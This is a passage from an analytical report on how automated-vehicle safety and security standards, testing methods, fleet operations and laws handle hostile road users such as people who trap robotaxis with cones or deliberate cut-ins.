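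The attacker's intent is also missing when the engineers decide how much risk is acceptable, and its absence matters at this stage. ISO's example acceptance criteria include a maximum number of incidents per hour and a rate of one accident per given distance. To apply such a criterion, the engineers need to know how often a car changes lanes beside a stationary vehicle in the way that causes the prediction error. If they rely on records of ordinary traffic, they may find that this almost never happens and reasonably decide to leave the error in the software.

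### Does the attacker's intent matter?

An engineer could argue that developers should work on handling cut-ins without considering the other driver's intent. A vehicle responds to the positions and speeds of other cars, and the braking it needs when someone cuts in is the same whatever the driver's motive. If it can handle every cut-in at a given speed and distance, it can handle a hostile one.

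This argument works well for any weakness that developers can remove completely. Once the researchers corrected the wrong setting in Autoware, the vehicle avoided the crash, and would have done so whether the other driver was hostile or careless. But developers cannot find and remove every weakness. They often justify leaving one in place by showing that the conditions that trigger it are rare, which works only if nobody is trying to create those conditions.

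Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company runs 1,000 identical robotaxis that all mishandle one configuration of nearby cars. Ordinary traffic produces this configuration once every 10 million kilometres. If each vehicle drives 200 kilometres a day, the fleet covers 73 million kilometres a year and meets the configuration by chance about seven times. If one encounter in 20 injures someone, this weakness causes an injury about once every three years.

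Now suppose that a hostile driver works out how to create the configuration and tries it ten times a week. The total is then:

encounters per year = (kilometres driven × rate per kilometre) + (attempts × success rate)

The table shows the encounters per year from each source. The last column shows the result if the configuration were ten times rarer in ordinary traffic.

| Source | Once in 10 million km | Once in 100 million km |
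|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic, whole fleet | 7.3 | 0.73 |
| One attacker who succeeds every time | 520 | 520 |
| One attacker who succeeds one time in four | 130 | 130 |

An attacker who succeeded every time would cause about 26 injuries a year. Making the configuration rarer in ordinary traffic would not reduce this number if the attacker could still create it.

An attacker also needs to discover the trick only once. Because the vehicles are identical, it works on all 1,000 of them, and anyone he tells can use it in another city. Human drivers vary much more, so a manoeuvre that makes one crash may not work on the next.

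The success rate is the most doubtful number in the illustration. Small driving errors made most of ACERO's attacks fail even in simulation, and the success rate on a real street could be far lower. Even if only one attempt in 100 succeeded, though, this one driver would cause about five encounters a year, nearly as many as the entire fleet has in ordinary traffic.

The simulated overtaking trap gives some evidence that a deliberate attacker can bring about what would rarely happen by chance. Fossa and colleagues found that the victim escaped when the attacking car only reacted to it, but not when the same car had information about the victim's timing. In ACERO's tests with pedestrians and cyclists, however, an unguided car caused about as many failures as a guided one.

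The argument that intent is irrelevant has a more basic problem with blocking attacks, which rely on the vehicle handling the innocent version of the situation well. A vehicle that responds perfectly to genuine lane closures will also stop for a fake one, and a vehicle that yields to every pedestrian will yield to a robber. Improving how the vehicle handles innocent situations will therefore not stop these attacks.

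### Are hostile road users a matter for the police?

Someone could argue that because intent matters, hostile road users are a job for the police. Human drivers already meet people who brake suddenly in front of them, block roads or try to rob them at traffic lights, and nobody expects a car maker to prove that its cars are safe from carjackers. A company that had to plan for every possible crime would never finish its safety case, and the criminal is the one to blame.

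Manufacturers cannot necessarily ignore an attack just because it is illegal. Hacking a car is a crime, for example, but UN Regulation 155 still requires manufacturers to protect their vehicles against it.

The comparison with human drivers also leaves out how those drivers protect themselves. A driver surrounded by cones can drive over them, and one who sees two men approaching can reverse. A robotaxi company has removed the person who makes these decisions, so it is reasonable to ask how they will be made instead.

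The police cannot deal with all of these attacks either. In Denver, prosecutors doubted that the man had committed a crime, because he had not damaged the vehicles. An attack that looks like a lawful manoeuvre would be even harder to prosecute, because the police might not realise it was an attack. In a review of how to test AI in vehicles, Fernández Llorca et al. (2025) warn that attackers go unpunished when their attacks are undetectable, particularly if the vehicle does not obviously misbehave. Their warning is about attacks on AI models, but it also applies to a driver who causes a crash and appears to be a bystander.

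The case for leaving an attack to the police is much stronger when automation makes no difference. If someone rams a car at high speed, it hardly matters whether a person or a computer is driving it. A sensible division might make the company responsible for the risk that automation adds, such as the risk from a whole fleet responding the same way, and leave the rest to criminal law. The overtaking trap is hard to classify because people also do this to human drivers, and nobody has measured whether automated vehicles are easier to trap.

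Fossa and colleagues also see a role for both engineering and society. They want engineers to make vehicles harder to mislead, but they think the moral problem lies with the people who deploy a hostile vehicle rather than with the vehicle.

### Gaps of wording, method and practice

Several researchers have described different kinds of gaps in safety and security analysis. Some come from a standard's wording, some from the method it gives engineers, and some from what engineers do in practice.

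| Kind of gap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Readers disagree about whether the text includes an attack | Whether a stranger with a cone commits feature abuse |
| Method | The text allows the attack, but the procedure misses or underrates it | Estimating hostile cut-ins from ordinary traffic |
| Practice | The text and procedure are adequate, but engineers do not use them | Testing a sign-reading system only on ordinary signs |

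ISO 21448 is unclear about whether "misuse" covers people outside the vehicle. The standard's introduction lists misuse by "other road participants" among the topics it covers, but Okada and Gallina, in *Safety of the Intended Functionality of External Human Interfaces*, write that misuse obviously excludes people outside the vehicle because they do not use the system. If specialists read the definition this way, other engineers probably do too. Their reading could help bring hostile road users into the analysis, because it supports limiting feature abuse to the vehicle's own users.

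Okada and Gallina focus more on method. They point out that ISO 21448 treats traffic from the perspective of a single vehicle and has no step for finding triggering conditions that come from people outside that vehicle. For some situations, they recommend starting from a section of road, such as an intersection, and looking for conflicts among everyone who needs to use it.

The researchers tried this on six incidents in Japan and the United States. They judged the vehicle's position the better starting point for four, including one in which an automated vehicle drove away after a police officer told it to stop, and the intersection better for the other two, in which one vehicle got stuck and another moved around a pedestrian who was still crossing. This is limited evidence, because there were only six incidents and the researchers classified them themselves. Still, the approach would suit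 a cone trap, which is a conflict over road space that also affects the traffic behind.

Pavlitska and colleagues argue that the limitations of neural networks cause failures that neither safety nor security analysis fully addresses alone. In one of their examples, a sticker on a vehicle makes a network interpret the vehicle as empty road. A hazard analysis would identify the danger of missing a vehicle, and a TARA would identify the threat of someone applying the sticker. Combining the two analyses should also help with altered signs.

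It would help less with the cone trap. A hazard analysis that starts from malfunctions can miss a correct stop, as can a TARA that starts from compromised data, so a team could do both and still miss the problem. Pavlitska and colleagues also consider only camera perception, which leaves out the planner, and base their risk ratings on their own judgement rather than incident data.

Fossa and colleagues argued in 2024 that cybersecurity should include interaction attacks, which, as far as they knew, nobody had fully recognised as a cybersecurity problem. Researchers have since begun to include them, as in the 2026 benchmark for manoeuvre attacks. But adding these attacks to a list such as the one in Regulation 155 would mainly fix its wording. Engineers would still need a method for deciding which asset the attacker has compromised.

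The review by Fernández Llorca et al., which grew out of a workshop with 21 academics, reports that many AI engineers see adversarial examples, such as a stop sign with misleading stickers, more as a performance issue than a security problem. This affects what the engineers test. A team concerned with performance might measure how often the software misreads ordinary signs, while a security team would look for the sticker that works best against it.

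Fernández Llorca et al. also grade attacks on a four-level scale. At the lowest level, researchers have found a weakness in a general AI method, and at the highest, the weakness has affected a vehicle on the road. Most of the attacks they list are at the second level, where researchers have demonstrated them on software for a driving task but not on a vehicle. The few road incidents in their list were probably accidents. They conclude that engineers lack realistic threat models because they have so few real attacks to learn from. They add that developers often optimise their models to pass an audit, so a vehicle might resist the stickers in a known test but not others.

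The review covers only security risks from AI components, so it does not consider blocking attacks, for which there is far more evidence from the street. Engineers can analyse the cone trap using dozens of reported incidents, and UL 4600 clearly covers it. A company that uses UL 4600 but leaves out the cone trap has not fully applied the standard.

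## Engineering, operational and legal responses

A company that includes the cone trap in its safety case still has to address it. It can test its vehicles against hostile behaviour, change how they drive, prepare its support staff, and rely on the law to deter attackers. Attackers can adapt to all of these measures, though some are harder to get around than others.

### Adversarial search as safety evidence

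If a company tests its vehicle on 3,000 cut-ins sampled at random from ordinary traffic and the vehicle handles them all, the company can be 95% confident that the vehicle would fail in fewer than about one in 1,000 such cut-ins. An adversarial search looks for the worst cases, so it cannot produce a failure rate for ordinary traffic. It finds specific failures, which developers can fix and retest.

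A search may find no flaws because the software is sound or because the search is weak. A company that used only the standard tool, which missed every flaw PlanFuzz found, might have concluded that its planner was sound. Developers can measure how well a search works by planting known flaws in a copy of the software and reporting how many it finds. If it finds 18 out of 20, then finding none in the real software is stronger evidence that the software is sound, at least for similar flaws.

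*Finding Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicle Stacks to Physical Adversaries* (Celik, Ukkusuri and colleagues, 2025) describes a joint project by Purdue University and the University of California, Santa Cruz. The team wrote safety rules in temporal logic, generated road scenes to test each rule, and searched in simulation for hostile manoeuvres that would break it. They used generative flow networks, a machine-learning method that looks for many different attacks instead of only the most damaging one. This variety is useful in a safety case because repairing one weakness may leave similar ones in place.

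The search can only find violations of the rules that the testers wrote. One of the project's illustrative rules, put into words, is:

always (a pedestrian is on the crosswalk → eventually the vehicle stops before the crosswalk)

A robotaxi that a prankster holds at a crosswalk for an hour satisfies this rule. To find blocking attacks, testers would need to add one such as:

always (someone is blocking the vehicle → within two minutes it leaves or a support worker responds)

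Celik and colleagues also wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, developers were not testing for malicious physical interaction, such as cones on the bonnet or hostile driving nearby. Their project ran during 2024, so this may be out of date. The Denver attacks have since given Waymo a strong reason to run such tests, and Emamy and colleagues have published a benchmark for manoeuvre attacks. Developers keep much of their testing private, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether practice has changed, but a regulator could ask to see the tests.

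### A simulated pedestrian who behaves like a person

Researchers often train simulated pedestrians to get hit, which can produce behaviour that no ordinary person would show. In *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model*, Wang, Dogar and Markkula (2026) were concerned that tuning a vehicle against such pedestrians will make it too cautious. They instead used COMMOTIONS, a model that imitates how people perceive traffic, decide and move. Its simulated pedestrians differ from one another, and each may act differently from one attempt to the next.

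The researchers first compared this model with the standard pedestrian in the CARLA simulator. A vehicle approached a zebra crossing at 30 km/h, and the pedestrian appeared when the vehicle was 6, 10, 14 or 18 seconds away. The human-like pedestrian crossed first in about 10% of runs at 6 seconds and in nearly all runs at 18 seconds, and the vehicle never hit it. The standard pedestrian took little account of the time available, and the vehicle hit it several times.

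The researchers then created 100 human-like individuals and searched for the vehicle arrival time that left the shortest gap between each individual and the vehicle passing the point where their paths crossed. They treated any gap under 1.5 seconds as unsafe, and found one for eight of the 100.

Finally, they tuned one setting in a simple driving controller, the distance at which it starts an emergency stop. They did this separately on the eight risky cases, on eight random human-like cases, and on eight cases with a rule-based "jaywalker" who might dash out, freeze in the road or turn back, then tested every version on the same 100 human-like pedestrians.

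| Cases used for tuning | Shortest time between the two | Runs with sudden braking | Average delay to the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original setting) | 1.05 s | 83% | 0.12 s |
| Risky human-like | 1.80 s | 17% | 0.05 s |
| Random human-like | 1.23 s | 11% | 0.04 s |
| Jaywalker | 1.62 s | 38% | 0.25 s |

Tuning on the risky human-like cases removed the unsafe encounters and reduced the delay. Tuning on the jaywalker also removed them, but the vehicle braked too early and lost five times as much time. But the comparison is biased towards the human-like cases, because the final test used the same pedestrian model and included the eight cases used for tuning. The researchers did not report how each version performed against the jaywalker.

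The jaywalker model may be the better test for hostile road users. It dashes out, freezes and turns back, which is odd for someone trying to cross but is something a person might do to tease a robotaxi. A company could use human-like pedestrian models to tune ordinary driving, then use hostile ones to check that the vehicle avoids a crash and can get away. An attacker could still do something that neither model includes, such as having a second person stand behind the vehicle.

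### Recognising hostile intent

If a vehicle could tell a robber from a tourist, it could respond to them differently. Khamis, Tong and Burns (2024), in *Responses to vulnerable road user's adversarial behavior*, describe one way to attempt this. General Motors applied for the patent in May 2023 and received it in 2025. The vehicle rates the risk that a pedestrian is hostile as none, low or high by combining three kinds of evidence:

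- how the person crosses, including who has the right of way, what signs or signals are present and how long the crossing takes
- whether the person's gestures and actions match known patterns of hostile behaviour
- whether sounds from the person match known hostile sounds

The vehicle then selects a response to suit the risk. The patent's main claim does not specify the responses, and a patent is not evidence that a method works on real roads.

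Even a good detector would raise mostly false alarms, because hostile pedestrians are rare. Suppose one pedestrian in 10,000 is hostile, and the detector flags 95% of hostile pedestrians but also 1% of innocent ones. Out of a million pedestrians, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag about 10,000, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct.

Waiting makes an alarm more likely to be right. If one in five people who stand in front of a robotaxi for two minutes is hostile, about 96% of the same detector's alarms at that point would be right. Judging by this example, which uses invented numbers, the time a person spends blocking the vehicle may be more useful than their gestures. However, a passenger could be in danger during those two minutes.

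False alarms matter less if the response is harmless. A vehicle could lock its doors and call a support worker whenever it detects possible hostility, but it should not become less likely to stop. Treating slow crossing as a sign of hostility is particularly risky because older and disabled people may need longer to cross. An attacker can also adapt by looking innocent, for instance by staring at a phone while standing in the way.

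### Assertive and unpredictable driving

With the payoffs in the crossing game described earlier, pedestrians would wait only if the chance that the vehicle would not stop were greater than 1 in 100. A company could not deliberately make its vehicles fail to stop that often. If people stepped in front of its fleet 10,000 times a year, the vehicles would hit more than 100 of them.

A company could instead program the vehicle to bluff by slowing down later or edging forward, but always stopping before it touches anyone. Like the bargaining that Soni and Fox tested, this might work on a commuter but not on someone determined to block the vehicle. One video of someone calling the bluff would teach others to do the same.

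Bluffing also reduces the margin for innocent mistakes. A vehicle that takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s² stops in a little over 5 metres from 20 km/h and in about 10 metres from 30 km/h. If a child runs out 7 metres ahead, the slower vehicle stops in time, while the faster one hits the child at about 21 km/h. Driving at the higher speed saves 1.8 seconds over a 30-metre stretch of road.

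Unpredictability is more promising against manoeuvre attacks, although varied timing would not help against a parked car. A planner could slightly vary when it accelerates and brakes without becoming more dangerous to bystanders, and the attacker in the overtaking trap would then have no advance warning. The variations should be small, because innocent drivers also need to predict what the vehicle will do.

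### Ways out of a blocked position

A vehicle that stops right behind another car, as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety allows, cannot steer around it. Stopping several metres back would leave room to pull out, but someone could then put a cone or another car in the gap.

Reversing works best before anyone gets behind the vehicle. If the vehicle reverses at 3 m/s and an attacker follows at a brisk walk of 2 m/s, it needs 20 seconds and 60 metres of clear road to get 20 metres away. A runner could keep up with it, and a second attacker could block it from behind. The vehicle therefore has a better chance of escaping if it leaves while people are still approaching, although it has the least evidence then that they are hostile.

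A support worker could also authorise a vehicle to drive slowly over a cone after checking the cameras for roadworks or a hidden obstacle. An attacker might respond by putting something solid under the cone. The recall of Waymo's robotaxis for entering closed freeway lanes also shows the risk of letting vehicles ignore cones too easily.

California's 2026 bill SB 1246 would require either a manual override or a way for remote staff to put the vehicle in neutral during an emergency, according to a State Assembly analysis. The state would also set reasonable response times for local technicians to reach the scene. These measures would help a fire crew push an empty robotaxi out of the way. They would do less for a passenger surrounded by robbers, because attackers can push a vehicle in neutral too. A manual override would also need to verify who was using it, or an impostor could drive the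 vehicle away.

### Support staff

A remote worker can often judge a situation that the planner cannot, such as whether a cone marks roadworks or a prank. The worker can also reassure the passenger, call the police and suggest another route. How much this helps depends on whether someone answers quickly and has permission to move the vehicle, as the Marina attack showed.

The Scottish Law Commission, summarising its 2022 report with the Law Commission of England and Wales, warned that many vehicles might need help at once during events such as the flash floods, petrol station queues and motorway protests of 2021. The two commissions recommended that operators have enough staff for peak demand and submit a safety case covering connectivity, staff training, and workers' boredom and inattention.

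Average demand is a poor guide to staffing. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 robotaxis, each vehicle needs three minutes of help once every 50 hours, which occupies one worker on average. If protesters block 40 vehicles at once and each case takes ten minutes, even a team of five would leave the last passengers waiting 70 minutes for help. A hostile group could deliberately cause such a delay by blocking empty vehicles while robbers target an occupied one.

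Answering calls from occupied vehicles first would help, since a worker can leave an empty robotaxi where it is unless it is blocking something important. Attackers could get around this by booking rides and making false calls for help, but the company could suspend the accounts they used.

### Camera evidence and shared incident reports

Video can help identify attackers. Stumpf reports that the police in Denver had photographs and video of the man, but his car's registration led only to a leasing company. Other attackers could cover their faces or use a borrowed car.

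Waymo has left some of the decision about enforcement to the police. Its spokesman, quoted by Tangermann, said the company supports officers taking whatever steps they consider appropriate when they see conduct that warrants enforcement. This is weaker than a promise to report every attack or to give passengers the video. A company could agree in advance to preserve footage whenever a passenger calls for help, and specify who may see it.

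Sharing incident reports across a fleet could keep more vehicles out of the same trap. When someone blocks one robotaxi, the company can temporarily send the others down another street. It can also alert support staff if a car involved in earlier attacks appears nearby. However, if every report closes a street to robotaxis for an hour, an attacker could clear the area by trapping one vehicle. The company could make this harder by closing only the affected block for a short time and having a worker review each closure.

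Sharing information about attacks between companies would help because an attacker who traps one brand of robotaxi may try the same method on another. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026) analyses an earlier version of that bill, which would set requirements for data management, remote staff and emergency response. If companies had to share records of how long their vehicles stayed blocked, regulators could compare the records. These might not show who caused an obstruction or why unless companies also recorded signs of hostile behaviour.

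### Interference offences in Britain

The British law commissions considered interference with automated vehicles, from hacking to spray-painting sensors and standing in front of a vehicle. They found that most conceivable forms were already crimes. Obstructing the highway and damaging a vehicle are offences whether or not the vehicle is automated, and the Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers hacking.

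They therefore proposed only small changes. The Scottish Law Commission summarises them as follows:

| Existing offence | Problem | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with a vehicle's mechanism | "Mechanism" may not include sensors or software | Include all physical parts of the automated vehicle and its installed software |
| Taking a vehicle without consent (England and Wales) | Some vehicles without driving seats fall outside the offence | Include all motor vehicles |
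| Causing danger to road users (England and Wales) | No aggravated offence for interference that leads to death or serious injury | Create one for cases where an automated vehicle causes the harm |

Their example for the second offence is a group who lift an automated pizza-delivery vehicle onto a bus shelter. This might not have been a crime under the law at the time.

The offence of causing danger is the most relevant to hostile road users. It applies when someone intentionally, and without lawful authority or reasonable cause, interferes with a vehicle, the road or traffic equipment in a way that a reasonable person would find obviously dangerous. Putting cones across a fast road could qualify. Trapping a robotaxi on a quiet street is less obviously dangerous and might not qualify, but it could still be an offence of obstructing the highway.

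The *Automated Vehicles Act* became law in May 2024. According to the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024), it implements the recommendations of the commissions' review, but this general statement does not establish that Parliament adopted each proposed change to the older interference offences. The Act most clearly matches the commissions' proposals on honesty. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) makes it an offence to give false safety information or withhold it, and a more serious offence if death or serious injury follows. These offences apply to the companies and their managers, so they would not deter someone who obstructs a vehicle with a traffic cone, but they could discourage a company from hiding its vehicles' weaknesses from the regulator. The government aims to implement the Act in 2027, according to SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*.

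### American proposals and the limits of deterrence

Some American bills cover related conduct but not blocking a robotaxi. The summary in the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2083* describes a 2021 proposal to prohibit people from overriding an automated vehicle's safety features. This ban would apply more clearly to someone who disables the brakes than to someone who stands in the road, because a person blocking the vehicle relies on its safety features working.

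Other proposals make the company responsible. *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports a new rule that penalises companies when their vehicles block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. This gives companies a reason to develop ways to free stuck vehicles and to employ more staff. But half an hour is a long time for a patient waiting for an ambulance, and an attacker who wants to hurt a company could hold a vehicle in place until the penalty applies. Exempting vehicles under attack would remove that motive, but it would also weaken the company's incentive to free them quickly.

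SB 1246 would likewise place duties on companies. Senator Dave Cortese, the bill's sponsor, said in *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles* that companies should not leave first responders "to figure out the consequences".

Legislators could instead make it a crime to obstruct an automated vehicle. The main objection is that a broad offence could cover ordinary walking. A person who crosses slowly, steps out by mistake or stops to look at a map may delay a robotaxi, and its cameras would record them. Police could also use such an offence against a peaceful march that incidentally delayed a robotaxi.

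According to 10TV, a Tennessee bill on road-blocking and riots would have given drivers immunity if they unintentionally hit someone said to be blocking a street, even if the person died. The bill was not about automated vehicles, but if a legislature gave robotaxi companies similar protection, they would have less reason to avoid people in the road.

A narrower offence could apply only to a person who deliberately keeps an occupied vehicle from leaving after having a clear chance to move away. This would exclude nearly all ordinary crossing and protests around empty vehicles. It would cover the most frightening attacks without requiring proof of damage, which was the obstacle in Denver. Prosecutors would still have to prove intent, and a person who stepped away every minute and returned would be harder to convict. Robbery and threats are already crimes, so the new offence would mostly help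 when attackers trap someone without robbing or threatening them. It would do little against a manoeuvre attack that looks like lawful driving.

### Adding hostile road users to the standards

Researchers have proposed several ways to account for hostile road users in safety and security engineering. Most of these proposals concern definitions or methods and would need further work to become clauses in a standard.

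| Authors | Proposal | How it would apply to a cone trap |
|---|---|---|
| Fossa and colleagues | Treat interaction attacks as a cybersecurity problem | Supports including the trap in a threat analysis, though their term covers only attacks by automated vehicles |
| Cassou-Mounat and colleagues | Add a roadside attacker to the threat analysis | Covers the cones better than the parked car |
| Okada and Gallina | Start some hazard analyses from a section of road | Includes the traffic held up behind the robotaxi |
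| Pavlitska and colleagues | Combine hazard and threat analysis for neural networks | Could miss it, because the network recognises the cones correctly |
| Celik and colleagues | Consider physical attacks throughout development | Gives engineers a reason to test for it before release |

A few amendments to existing standards would settle much of the disagreement. ISO 21448 could state that feature abuse refers only to a vehicle's own users, so that a stranger's behaviour counts as part of the driving scenario. ISO/SAE 21434 could list the availability of a journey as an example of something to protect. Both could also require the safety and security teams to share with each other any scenario that someone could create on purpose. The security team would estimate how easily an attacker could repeat the scenario, and the safety team would use that estimate alongside the scenario's frequency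 in ordinary traffic.

Car makers could object that a requirement to analyse attacks would cover an unlimited number of crimes, so the standards could limit it to attacks that exploit the vehicle's automated responses. This limit would exclude ramming and arson. A list of named attacks would be easier to audit, but attackers could read it and try something else. A requirement to review the analysis after each new kind of incident would be harder to evade, provided that companies record blocking attacks even when nobody is hurt.
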